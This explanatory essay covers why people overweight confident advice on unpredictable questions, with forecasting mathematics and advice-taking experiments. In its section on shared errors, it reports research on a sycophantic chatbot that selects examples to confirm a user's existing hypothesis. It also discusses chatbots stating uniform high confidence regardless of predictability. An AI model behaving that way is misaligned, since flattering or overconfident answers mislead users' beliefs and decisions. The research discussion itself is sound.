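# Why People Overweight Confident AI Advice on Unpredictable Questions

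## Unpredictable outcomes and how advice-taking is measured

Advice-taking means revising one's own judgment after learning someone else's. Psychologists first studied it with human advisers, and later with statistical models and chatbots. An adviser could know the answers to many of the questions people ask, but nobody can say with confidence where a share price will stand next month, who will win a close match or how one patient will fare. Chatbots answer such questions about as fluently as they answer questions about geography.

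A person thinking of buying a share that trades at $100 guesses that it will be worth $102 in a month. She then asks a chatbot, which predicts $112 and gives several paragraphs on earnings, demand for the company's products and interest rates. She revises her guess to $109. Even if every fact in the reply is true and the reasoning is sound, the price will still depend on news that has not happened yet. Whether she was right to move from $102 to $109 is a separate question from how sure she should now be of $109, and the two need different measures.

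### Two kinds of uncertainty

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be removed by getting it, from aleatory uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is irreducible: it remains however much the forecaster knows, because the outcome depends on chance or on events nobody can foresee. Their opening example is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55/45, and this uncertainty was epistemic because it concerned a fact he didn't know. Whether the raid would then succeed depended partly on mechanical failures and other accidents that nobody could have foreseen from intelligence reports.

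The kind of uncertainty can change while the odds stay the same. Before a coin is tossed, the outcome is pure chance. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the odds are still even, but the uncertainty is now epistemic because lifting the hand would resolve it. Similarly, the investor can look up last month's closing price but not next month's.

Most real questions mix the two kinds of doubt. A trivia question is at one end of the scale, where all the doubt is epistemic, and a coin toss is at the other. A medical prognosis falls somewhere between. Tests can establish how far a disease has advanced, and records can show how often similar patients recover, but whether this patient will recover remains partly uncertain. A sports score is closer to the coin toss. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, gave people a statistical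 model's forecasts of American football games. One forecast had a best guess of 45 total points and a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Some of that range may reflect facts the model lacked, but it was based on past results and shows how much uncertainty remains in a competent forecast. A share price a month ahead is also close to the coin toss. Research can remove some of the doubt about the company, but traders act quickly on useful information, so today's price already reflects much of what a diligent investor or a chatbot could find out.

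People have a rough sense of this scale. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017), about 200 people gave probabilities for questions from twelve domains and rated how knowable each answer was, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.45 for a question about the size of two US states, 3.96 for house prices, 3.11 for rainfall and 2.40 for a soccer match. Participants also gave less extreme probabilities when they thought the outcome depended more on chance. When asked which of two oceans is larger, 43% answered with 0% or 100%, while almost nobody claimed certainty about a football game. These ratings measure how knowable an answer seems, which may differ from how predictable it is. Investors, for example, disagree about the stock market, and *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that those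 who consider its movements more knowable are also more likely to seek expert guidance. The people who ask for a share forecast may therefore be the ones most inclined to think that a good forecast exists.

The distinction matters for confidence because equally strong evidence can support different degrees of belief. In Fox and Ülkümen's example, someone who is confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should put the probability that it is larger at 1. Someone equally confident that Norway's soccer team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a particular match. Similarly, someone can be convinced that a company is in good health and still be unsure how it will perform.

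The way a question is presented can change how predictable its outcome seems. In a small demonstration with 75 basketball fans, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked some for the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on a given date. Others got the same question alongside the dates of two further games between the teams. The average answer was 72% in the first group and 63% in the second, apparently because the list of dates drew attention to how results vary from game to game. The demonstration didn't involve share prices, but a reply that discusses only one company's prospects resembles the single-game question more than the one with other games listed.

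Wording is also a cue to the kind of uncertainty involved. Fox and Ülkümen report that speakers tend to use "I am 90% sure" for gaps in their own knowledge and "there is a 90% chance" for outcomes that vary, and that listeners notice the difference. A share price forecast that begins "I am 90% sure" may therefore lead a reader to treat the price as a fact that the adviser almost knows.

### The judge-advisor experiment

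The investor's three numbers are what a researcher would collect in a judge-advisor experiment, the standard design in this field. A participant, the "judge", gives a first judgment, sees the advice and then gives a final judgment. Researchers summarise the change as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

For the investor this is (109 − 102) / (112 − 102), or 0.7, which means that she moved seven tenths of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it outright. A negative value means that she moved away from it, and a value above 1 means that she moved past it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, describe the same quantity as the weight given to the advice in an average: $109 is 0.7 × $112 plus 0.3 × $102. Averaging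 across participants can hide how individuals behave. A group mean of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half ignored it and half copied it.

The formula also works poorly when the first judgment is close to the advice. If the investor had first guessed $111, a one-dollar change would have counted as complete adoption, and if she had guessed $112, the weight would have been undefined. In one of their football experiments, Gaertig and Simmons had 1,166 people predict the total points in 12 upcoming games, see the model's prediction and predict again. They dropped every case in which the participant's first number was within one point of the model's, more than 13% of the observations, and capped the remaining weights at −1 and 1. These repairs are reasonable, but dropping those cases excludes agreement, which might well make people more confident without changing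 their predictions.

A larger limitation is that the weight measures how far the investor moved towards the advice, but not whether she was right to move that far. If the share ends the month at $95, she would have done better to keep her $102. If it ends at $115, she would have done better to adopt the chatbot's number. Neither result shows that 0.7 was too much or too little, because one month's price is mostly luck. The right weight depends on how accurate the advice tends to be compared with her own guesses, which takes many forecasts to establish. Overweighting means moving further towards the advice than its relative accuracy justifies, so it can't be identified without that comparison.

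### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual measure of confidence is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 40% of the events she rates at 40% occur, about 60% of those she rates at 60%, and so on.

To apply this to the share, we can ask a yes-or-no question instead of forecasting the price, such as whether the price will be higher in a month than it is today. We'll assume the true chance that it will be higher is 55%. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

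| Stated chance of a rise | Score if it rises | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.3700 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The expected score is the average of the two middle columns, weighted by 0.55 and 0.45. For a true chance p and a stated chance q, it equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, here 0.2475, reflects uncertainty that a forecaster who knows only the true chance cannot avoid. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Because the true chance here is close to even, this penalty is only 0.0025 for someone who says 50%, but 0.1225 for someone who says 90%.

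The harm from overconfidence is hard to see in any one case. The share rises 55% of the time, and each time it does, the forecaster who said 90% scores better than the one who correctly said 55%. Even over ten independent forecasts like this, the overconfident forecaster has the better total score about one time in ten. An investor who checks a chatbot's confident prediction of a rise against next month's price will, more often than not, find that the price rose.

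The score originated in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures above. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would get the best score, 0.42 on his scale, by stating 30% every time. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so they contained information beyond that 30%. The 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in the class of cases the question belongs to. Brier argued that a forecaster with no skill should state the base rate instead of predicting the more likely outcome with certainty.

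A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that someone who gives every baseball team a 50% chance may be well calibrated but does not identify which teams are better. Resolution is their term for the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. In three of their studies, people who saw the events as more knowable gave more extreme probabilities and had better resolution but worse calibration. These differences roughly cancelled out in the overall score, so a single accuracy figure can stay about the same while unjustified certainty rises.

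### Overweighting, excess confidence and overreliance

A person has excess confidence if, after receiving advice, they are surer of an outcome than its predictability justifies. For example, an investor who is 90% sure after the advice that the price will rise, when the true chance is 55%, has excess confidence whether or not she changed her price estimate.

Overconfidence can occur without overweighting, as the football forecasts illustrate. In every study where Gaertig and Simmons meant the model's advice to be good, its guesses were closer to the final scores, on average, than the participants' own. A participant would usually have been wise to adopt the model's 45 points outright, but she would have been badly overconfident if she then felt sure that the total would land within a few points of 45. The reverse is also possible. The investor would overweight the advice if she fully adopted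 the $112 estimate of a chatbot no more accurate than she is, but she would keep a sensible view of the uncertainty if she still expected the price to end anywhere between $85 and $140.

Studies of AI more often use a third term, overreliance, which covers following AI advice when it is wrong or adds nothing. Researchers mostly measure only the first of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, 20 of which collected a decision before and after the advice. In the traditional scheme, accepting incorrect advice is overreliance and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A participant who starts with a wrong answer, sees the same answer from the AI and keeps it therefore counts as over-relying, even though her answer didn't change. A newer scheme, about as common in the sample, counts only cases in which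 the person and the AI initially disagreed.

Both schemes need a correct answer to grade against, and on an unpredictable question that answer comes late and shows little about whether the person was right to rely on the advice. If the chatbot's advice is that the share will rise, an investor who follows it is graded as relying appropriately in 55 months out of 100 and over-relying in the other 45, even though the evidence and the behaviour are the same each time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and criticises it for depending on how events happen to turn out. It proposes strategy-graded reliance instead, which judges reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. This is much closer to the test for overweighting, but it still does not measure how sure the person became.

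"Confidence" can also refer to different things. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot for health information, rather than their confidence that a particular outcome will occur. They also observe that much of the research on reliance uses tasks with a verifiable correct answer. Those results may not apply to outcomes that are still open, so experiments on these outcomes, such as one on Nvidia's share price, are especially valuable.

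Some of them probably transfer. If people defer to a fluent answer because they cannot check it, they have at least as much reason to defer when nobody can. Remedies are less likely to transfer. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Training or an interface that sharpens this ability can help with a trivia question or a flawed calculation, where there is an error to find. The investor looking at $112 has no such error to find, and she could confirm every figure in the chatbot's reply without getting any closer to knowing the price.

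## How much weight and confidence a forecast deserves

To judge whether the investor moved her forecast too far towards the chatbot's, we need to know how far she should have moved it. We can work this out with a simple model. Suppose that next month's share price is the sum of a predictable part, which is the best estimate anyone could make today, and chance, which moves the price up or down by an amount that averages zero. The investor and the chatbot each estimate the predictable part. For now, we'll assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent of each other and of chance.

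### The best weight on advice

Variance, the average squared error of an unbiased estimate, measures how inaccurate each estimate is. Let H be the variance of the investor's errors, A that of the chatbot's and C that of chance. If she puts a weight w on the advice and 1 − w on her own estimate, the expected squared error of her final forecast is

w²A + (1 − w)²H + C

This is smallest when wA = (1 − w)H, so the best weight is

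w = H / (H + A)

At that weight the expected squared error is HA / (H + A) + C. The best weight doesn't depend on C because chance adds C to the expected squared error of every forecast she could make.

Suppose H is 4 and A is 1, so her estimate of the predictable part is typically off by about $2 and the chatbot's by about $1. The best weight to give the chatbot's forecast is then 0.8. If she guesses $102 and the chatbot predicts $105, she should move to $104.40. The table compares this with her other options, first for an outcome that doesn't depend on chance and then for one where chance adds a variance of 95.

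| Final forecast | Expected squared error, no chance | Expected squared error, chance variance 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 4 | 99 |
| Equal average | 1.25 | 96.25 |
| The chatbot's estimate | 1 | 96 |
| Weight of 0.8 on the chatbot | 0.8 | 95.8 |

Good advice removes four fifths of her expected squared error when chance plays no part in the outcome and about 3% when it does, although she should follow the advice equally closely in both cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, an outcome without chance would fall within about $1.75 of her final forecast 95% of the time. With chance, the range is about $19 above or below her forecast, barely narrower than the $19.50 she started with. She is therefore right to move most of the way to the chatbot's number, but she is overconfident if she then feels much surer of the price.

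### Shared errors, bias and base rates

The investor and the chatbot may both have relied on the same optimistic news coverage. Bates and Granger worked out the best weight for this case in 1969, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, recount in their review of the field. If K is the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, the weight on the advice becomes

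w = (H − K) / (H + A − 2K)

With variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, K and the best weight are both 1. The investor should adopt the chatbot's number unchanged, because her own estimate no longer adds anything. Shared errors can therefore justify more deference to the better forecaster, even though they reduce the benefit of having two forecasts.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of asking several chatbots. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. If n equally accurate sources have errors that all correlate at r, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent sources, and adding more can't raise that number above two. In *Preference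 Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time.

Models from different companies also tend to be wrong together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how far they share mistakes, because their forecasts are all measured against the same outcome, and an unforeseeable outcome makes every forecaster wrong at once. In the version of the share example that includes chance, the investor's and the chatbot's errors about the predictable part are independent,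 yet their errors about the price correlate at 0.97. Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", which is better evidence of a shared bias. Whether or not chatbots share a bias, their agreement is weak evidence about how an unpredictable event will turn out.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a forecast as the truth plus a constant bias plus random error. Averaging forecasts reduces the random error but does not remove a bias that the forecasters share. If the investor knows that the chatbot's estimates run $2 too high, she can subtract $2 and keep the weight of 0.8. If she knows the size of the bias but not its direction, its square counts as extra error and the best weight falls to 4 / (4 + 1 + 4), or 0.44.

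*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) explains the gain from averaging through "bracketing", which happens when two estimates fall on either side of the truth. If the truth is 100, guesses of 94 and 110 are wrong by 8 on average, while their midpoint is wrong by only 2. When both guesses are too high, the midpoint's error equals their average error. Bracketing is rare when the outcome depends heavily on chance. In the share example, the two estimates fall on either side of the predictable part half the time, but on either side of the actual price only about 7% of the time.

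A chatbot can also be biased towards whatever the user already thinks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) modelled a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's current hypothesis. The modelled user revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the world. Even without wishful thinking, the user becomes surer of the hypothesis with each example, but on average gets no closer to the truth.

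Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among participants who saw further sequences chosen without regard to their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using an ordinary chatbot. The puzzle had a discoverable answer, but the argument applies at least as well to forecasts. If an investor tells a chatbot that she expects prices to rise and it gives her five reasons they might, she may have learned only that such reasons exist.

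The formula for the best weight also omits any good starting point the investor may have besides the two estimates, because it divides all the weight between her and the chatbot. Suppose the predictable part of the price is rarely far from today's $100, with a variance of only 0.25 around that figure, and neither estimate already reflects this. Weighting all three numbers by the inverse of their variances gives 76% to the $100, 19% to the chatbot and 5% to the investor, so the chatbot still deserves four times her weight, but neither deserves much. Her forecast is then about $101, rather than $104.40.

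At the extreme, the advice contains no information beyond the base rate. If shares of a certain kind rise in 55% of months, and a chatbot's predictions of a rise come true no more often than that, the right probability of a rise is 55%, whatever the chatbot predicts and however long or detailed its explanation is.

### When it is rational to trust a confident adviser

People rarely know the error variances, so they use an adviser's confidence as a clue. This is the confidence heuristic, which Thomas and McFadyen proposed in a 1995 game-theoretic model. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Only one has heard reports of both places, and she states her preference more firmly. Her friend does well to follow her because they want the same outcome and her firmness reflects what she knows. A used-car dealer's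 confidence deserves less trust because the dealer gains from a sale whatever the state of the car.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge works only if advisers have no motive to mislead and sound more confident when they know more. A chatbot may meet the first condition, but it fails the second if it sounds equally sure about the capital of Peru and next month's share price.

*Deference Done Better*, a 2021 philosophy paper by Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, gives a more exact standard for trust. It defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. It proves that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure. Deference can also be limited to one subject. *local trust*, a LessWrong post explaining this work, notes that a weather service deserves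 deference about rain but not about Nvidia's share price in ten years.

The same post shows that a listener can defer to a forecaster without adopting her exact estimates. In its example, someone who initially puts the chance of rain at 40% consults Alice, a good but slightly overconfident forecaster. When Alice says 75%, the listener should believe 70%. Rain is even more likely on the days when Alice is certain, so it rains on 75% of all the days when she gives at least 75%. The listener would therefore still do better to let her decide which bets on rain to take than to decide without her forecast.

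A more overconfident adviser fails this standard even if its advice contains information. Imagine a chatbot that gives a 90% chance for half of all questions and 10% for the rest. The events it rates at 90% happen 60% of the time, and those it rates at 10% happen 40% of the time. Someone who follows it on even-money bets will win 60% of them. But its stated probabilities have an expected Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who trusted its 90% enough to risk $4 to win $1 would lose $1 per bet on average. The best correction is to read 90% as 60% and 10% as 40%, which lowers the expected score to 0.24.

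### Why experience corrects slowly

To read the chatbot's 90% as 60%, a user must know its record, and on unpredictable questions a record takes a long time to become informative. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a share will rise or fall, and we want to know whether she is right 55% of the time or merely guessing. A reasonable test would pass a guesser no more than 5% of the time and recognise a true 55% forecaster 80% of the time. The number of independent forecasts it needs is about

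[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 616

At one forecast a week, it would take nearly 12 years to tell a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from someone who guesses between two options. After 20 forecasts, the better forecaster would have 11 right on average, but a guesser gets 11 or more right about 41% of the time. By contrast, eight questions are enough to tell someone who answers 90% of trivia questions correctly from a guesser.

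Chance also makes the best weight hard to learn. With no chance in the outcome, the investor could estimate her weight of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1 from about 16 past pairs of forecasts. With a chance variance of 95, she would need about 1,900 pairs. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that errors in an estimated weight add to the error of the combined forecast, so estimated weights often do worse than an equal average. In the share example, the investor would need more than 210 past forecasts before an estimated weight beat a plain average. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are also hard to beat in practice. For example, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition. So when the investor has little evidence about who is more accurate, averaging her forecast equally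 with the chatbot's is a sensible default, provided both contain some information.

Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect than a small amount of skill. If a chatbot puts the chance of a rise at 90% every month and the price rises in only 55% of months, eleven forecasts are enough to detect the overconfidence under the same 5% and 80% standards. But this works only if the chatbot gives a probability and the user keeps a record. If the chatbot instead predicts a rise in several fluent paragraphs without a probability, the user can check only the direction, which requires the 12-year test.

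### Where excess confidence does harm

If nobody can predict an outcome, a person may lose nothing by following a chatbot's choice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define over-reliance as choosing the AI's recommendation over one's own more often than a rational decision-maker would. When the person and the AI are both uninformative, they note, every level of reliance leads to about the same payoff, so they measure mistakes by the payoff lost. For example, someone who calls coin tosses on a chatbot's advice wins as often as someone who ignores it. The harm comes from other decisions people make because they feel sure of the prediction.

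One such decision is how much to pay for advice. On a $100 bet at even money, a tip that is right 70% of the time has an expected value of $40. A tip that is right half the time is worth nothing, so a buyer who believes it is right 70% of the time could lose up to $40 a bet in fees.

A bettor who stakes too much because a forecast is overconfident can lose most of his money. The Kelly rule sets each stake so that a bettor's money grows fastest over a long series of bets. On an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, it sets the stake at a share 2p − 1 of his money. A bettor who hears 70% stakes 40% each time, but if the true chance is 50%, he should stake nothing. Each win multiplies his money by 1.4 and each loss by 0.6, so a win and a loss leave him with 84% of what he had. After ten bets with five wins, he has 0.84⁵, or about 42%, of his starting money. It would take about 35 bets to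 show that the true chance was 50% rather than 70%, and with as many losses as wins, he would have about 5% left by then.

A bettor who is overconfident in useful advice can still lose money. Suppose he bets at even odds and the true chance of winning is 55%. The Kelly stake, which maximizes long-run growth, is then 10% of his money on each bet. After 100 bets with 55 wins, that stake would have increased his money by 65%. If he had believed the chance was 70% and staked the corresponding 40%, the same bets would have left him with about 1% of what he started with.

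Excess confidence can also stop people from protecting themselves. With a forecast of $104.40 and the chance variance from the earlier example, the price has about a 7% chance of ending below $90. An investor who expects it to land within $2 of her forecast has no reason to insure against that fall or keep cash in reserve. A patient who feels certain of recovering may put off arranging sick leave or help at home, even if recovery is the most likely outcome.

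When many people consult the same chatbot, they share its errors, which don't cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Suppose a thousand investors make independent estimates of the predictable part, each with an error variance of 4. The average of their estimates has an error variance of only 0.004. If each investor gives the same chatbot's forecast a weight of 0.8, the weight that minimizes error, their individual error variance falls to 0.8, but the error variance of their average rises to 0.64, which is 160 times higher. If they also stake too much, they will all bet on the same side and lose at the same time.

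Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but Spiro could explain the shift by their movement towards the actual outcomes. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, since their own combined forecasts were much more accurate.

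Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, then showed them estimates drawn at random from those of other students. Because advisers and recipients were about equally accurate, the best weight was around 0.5 on average. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, so they adjusted their estimates too little. The model only shows how much weight people should give advice, so it doesn't predict this reluctance or whether a fluent chatbot would overcome it.

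## Experiments with human advisers

In most judge-advisor experiments with human advisers, people give advice too little weight. Across 129 samples and more than 17,000 participants, the average weight on advice is 0.39. If judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, so the typical participant moves about four fifths as far toward the advice as she should. The true average may be lower. The pattern of published results suggests that some studies with low weights were never published, and researchers often record a weight of zero when a participant moves away from the advice, which raises the average.

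The average in this research covers very different kinds of advice, and some resemble a chatbot's share forecast more than others. People may therefore defer to such a forecast, even though the average might lead readers to expect them to ignore it.

### Too little weight on good advice, too much on bad

If everyone moved 39% of the way towards the advice, and the two estimates were equally accurate, the expected squared error would be only about 5% above the minimum. But 0.39 is an average, and many people move much more or less than that. Helmer and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates ignoring the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies participants ignored the advice more often than they compromised. Neither ignoring advice nor copying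 an equally accurate adviser reduces a person's expected error.

People also distinguish too little between good and bad advisers. On average, they give a weight of 0.48 to advisers whom the researchers describe as good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. A weight of 0.48 is far too low for an adviser like the chatbot in the earlier example, for which the right weight was 0.8. But 0.32 is too high for any adviser whose error variance is more than about twice the judge's. People can therefore underweight good advice and overweight bad advice in the same experiment.

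Part of the reason may be social. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high training on a judgment task, then offered them advice. Participants took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, as they should, but even the experienced ones took some from novices. Harvey and Fischer concluded that people are reluctant to reject help completely.

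Participants who know nothing about the adviser's quality give advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. These averages come from different studies, and the second group includes matters of opinion, such as ratings of a service, so unpredictability may not explain the gap. A weight of 0.55 isn't clearly excessive, since it is close to the best weight for an adviser as accurate as the participant, but it would be too high if the adviser knew much less.

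The best-known claim that people overweight advice on hard questions is now in doubt. Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported two studies in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), in which people overweighted advice on difficult tasks and underweighted it on easy ones. In 2024, Moore wrote on the paper's Many Co-Authors page, which describes the origin of its data, that he believes Gino collected and analysed the data and that he never had the raw data. He added that a replication had failed to confirm the results and that he was unsure what to think about the paper's claims. Even if the finding is sound, it applies to hard questions, which are not necessarily unpredictable.

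### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

An adviser's confidence is a more likely reason people defer to bad forecasts. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other always predicted the same direction as the first but with 15 percentage points more confidence, such as 80% instead of 65%. Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks.

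In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought he was. About two thirds would rather have hired him, according to Wake Forest University (2001), which publicised the research.

Confidence alone may not explain this preference. If the moderate adviser had said 75% for every stock and the confident one 90%, the confident adviser would have had a worse average Brier score (0.21 against 0.1875), but a student who compared the two stock by stock would have seen him score better on three out of four.

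In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Forecasters whose confidence varied more also seemed more expert. An adviser who sounds equally sure about everything should therefore lose some credibility, at least with people who ask several kinds of question and notice the lack of variation.

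If customers reward confidence, advisers who compete for them have a reason to exaggerate it. Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) links excessive confidence to this competition.

### What happens when confident advisers are wrong

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues proposed a more hopeful account, the calibration hypothesis, which holds that people presume a confident adviser is well calibrated until they see evidence against it. They gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's.

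*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested the two ideas against each other. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They assigned probabilities to ten-pound weight ranges, saw an adviser's estimate and then revised their own. Each participant had one fictional adviser, whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30% and who was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time.

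With this feedback, confidence helped only the accurate advisers. Participants rated accurate advisers' credibility at 4.00 out of 5 when they were confident and 3.67 when they were not. They rated inaccurate advisers at 2.23 when they were confident and 2.84 when they were not. For five more photographs, the advisers gave estimates without stating their confidence. Participants gave a weight of 0.84 to the advisers who had been accurate and 0.54 to those who had not, and the advisers' earlier confidence made no detectable difference.

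The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback on the adviser's accuracy. Some participants received it for free, some never received it, and some could get it for one lottery ticket per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight on confident adviser | Weight on unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

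The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are statistically significant. So people judged advisers by their record when they could see it for free, and otherwise relied on confidence. Without feedback, they gave accurate and inaccurate advisers almost the same weight (0.77 and 0.79).

Participants rated the credibility of confident advisers at 3.54 when they couldn't see the advisers' record, well below the 4.41 they gave to confident advisers they had seen to be right. Despite these doubts, they moved their answers about as far towards the advice of a confident, accurate adviser when the record was hidden as when they knew it.

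Confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. When participants had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Declining could be sensible, since feedback cost one ticket, half the most that anyone could earn from a photograph. But a check is more informative when the adviser is confident, because a single wrong answer is strong evidence against someone who claims to be 95% sure and almost none against someone who claims to be 30% sure.

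These weights do not show that participants overweighted the advice. Sah and colleagues told participants that the advisers had seen full-body pictures, so participants had good reason to move a long way towards the advice. The researchers also reduced each participant's probabilities to a single best guess, so the results show how far participants moved but not how sure they became.

### Why unpredictable questions favour the confident adviser

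In experiments with photographs, people can identify a bad adviser within minutes, after five wrong answers in a row. A share forecast takes a month to check, and a political prediction may be too vague to check at all. Even a known outcome reveals little about the adviser, because detecting a small amount of skill could take nearly 12 years of weekly forecasts. An investor can look up the share price for free, but informative feedback on the forecaster is hard to get or unavailable. Sah and colleagues found that confidence persuades under these conditions.

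People who lack feedback may also judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them. In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give more credit for agreement when they were already confident in their own view. This is a reasonable way to judge advisers if people are more often right when they feel confident, as they may be about something they have just seen. It can mislead them on an unpredictable question. An investor who feels sure that a share will rise will come to trust any adviser who says the same, although neither of them knows whether it will.

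### Paying for predictions of coin flips

An early run of correct predictions can persuade people even without a confident adviser. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested this with 378 university students in Thailand and Singapore, who bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, a different volunteer made each flip, and the coin changed after the second and fourth flips. Each student also had five sealed, numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Before each bet, they could pay 10 tokens to open the envelope for that flip. Those who didn't pay opened it for free afterward, so everyone could see whether the prediction had been right.

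The predictions gave no information about how the coin would land. Powdthavee and Riyanto put "heads" in half of the envelopes for each round and "tails" in the other half. They arranged the envelopes so that, of the students who had seen only correct predictions, about half would see another correct one on the next flip. After four flips, 23 students had seen four correct predictions.

Most students sensibly declined to buy the first prediction, with only 55 of 378 buying it. Among the other 323, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction bought the second, and 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions bought the fifth. Students who had seen a mix of correct and wrong predictions bought only 1% to 4% of the time. Seeing four wrong predictions in a row also made students more likely to buy, and 17% of them bought the fifth, though some may have planned to bet against it.

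Students who bought a prediction followed it in 72% to 89% of cases, depending on the round. In the last three rounds they also bet roughly 27% to 51% more than those who had not bought one, although the difference in the fourth round was not statistically significant. The larger bets suggest that streaks of correct predictions made people surer of the outcome as well as more willing to pay. Students tended to bet against streaks in the coin flips, even though they expected streaks of correct predictions in the envelopes to continue. After two heads, they were about 30 percentage points less likely to choose heads.

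The experiment gave no evidence that statistical skill protected the students. They took a paid test of probability, and a streak of correct predictions increased buying about as much among high scorers as among low scorers. However, there were so few long streaks that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

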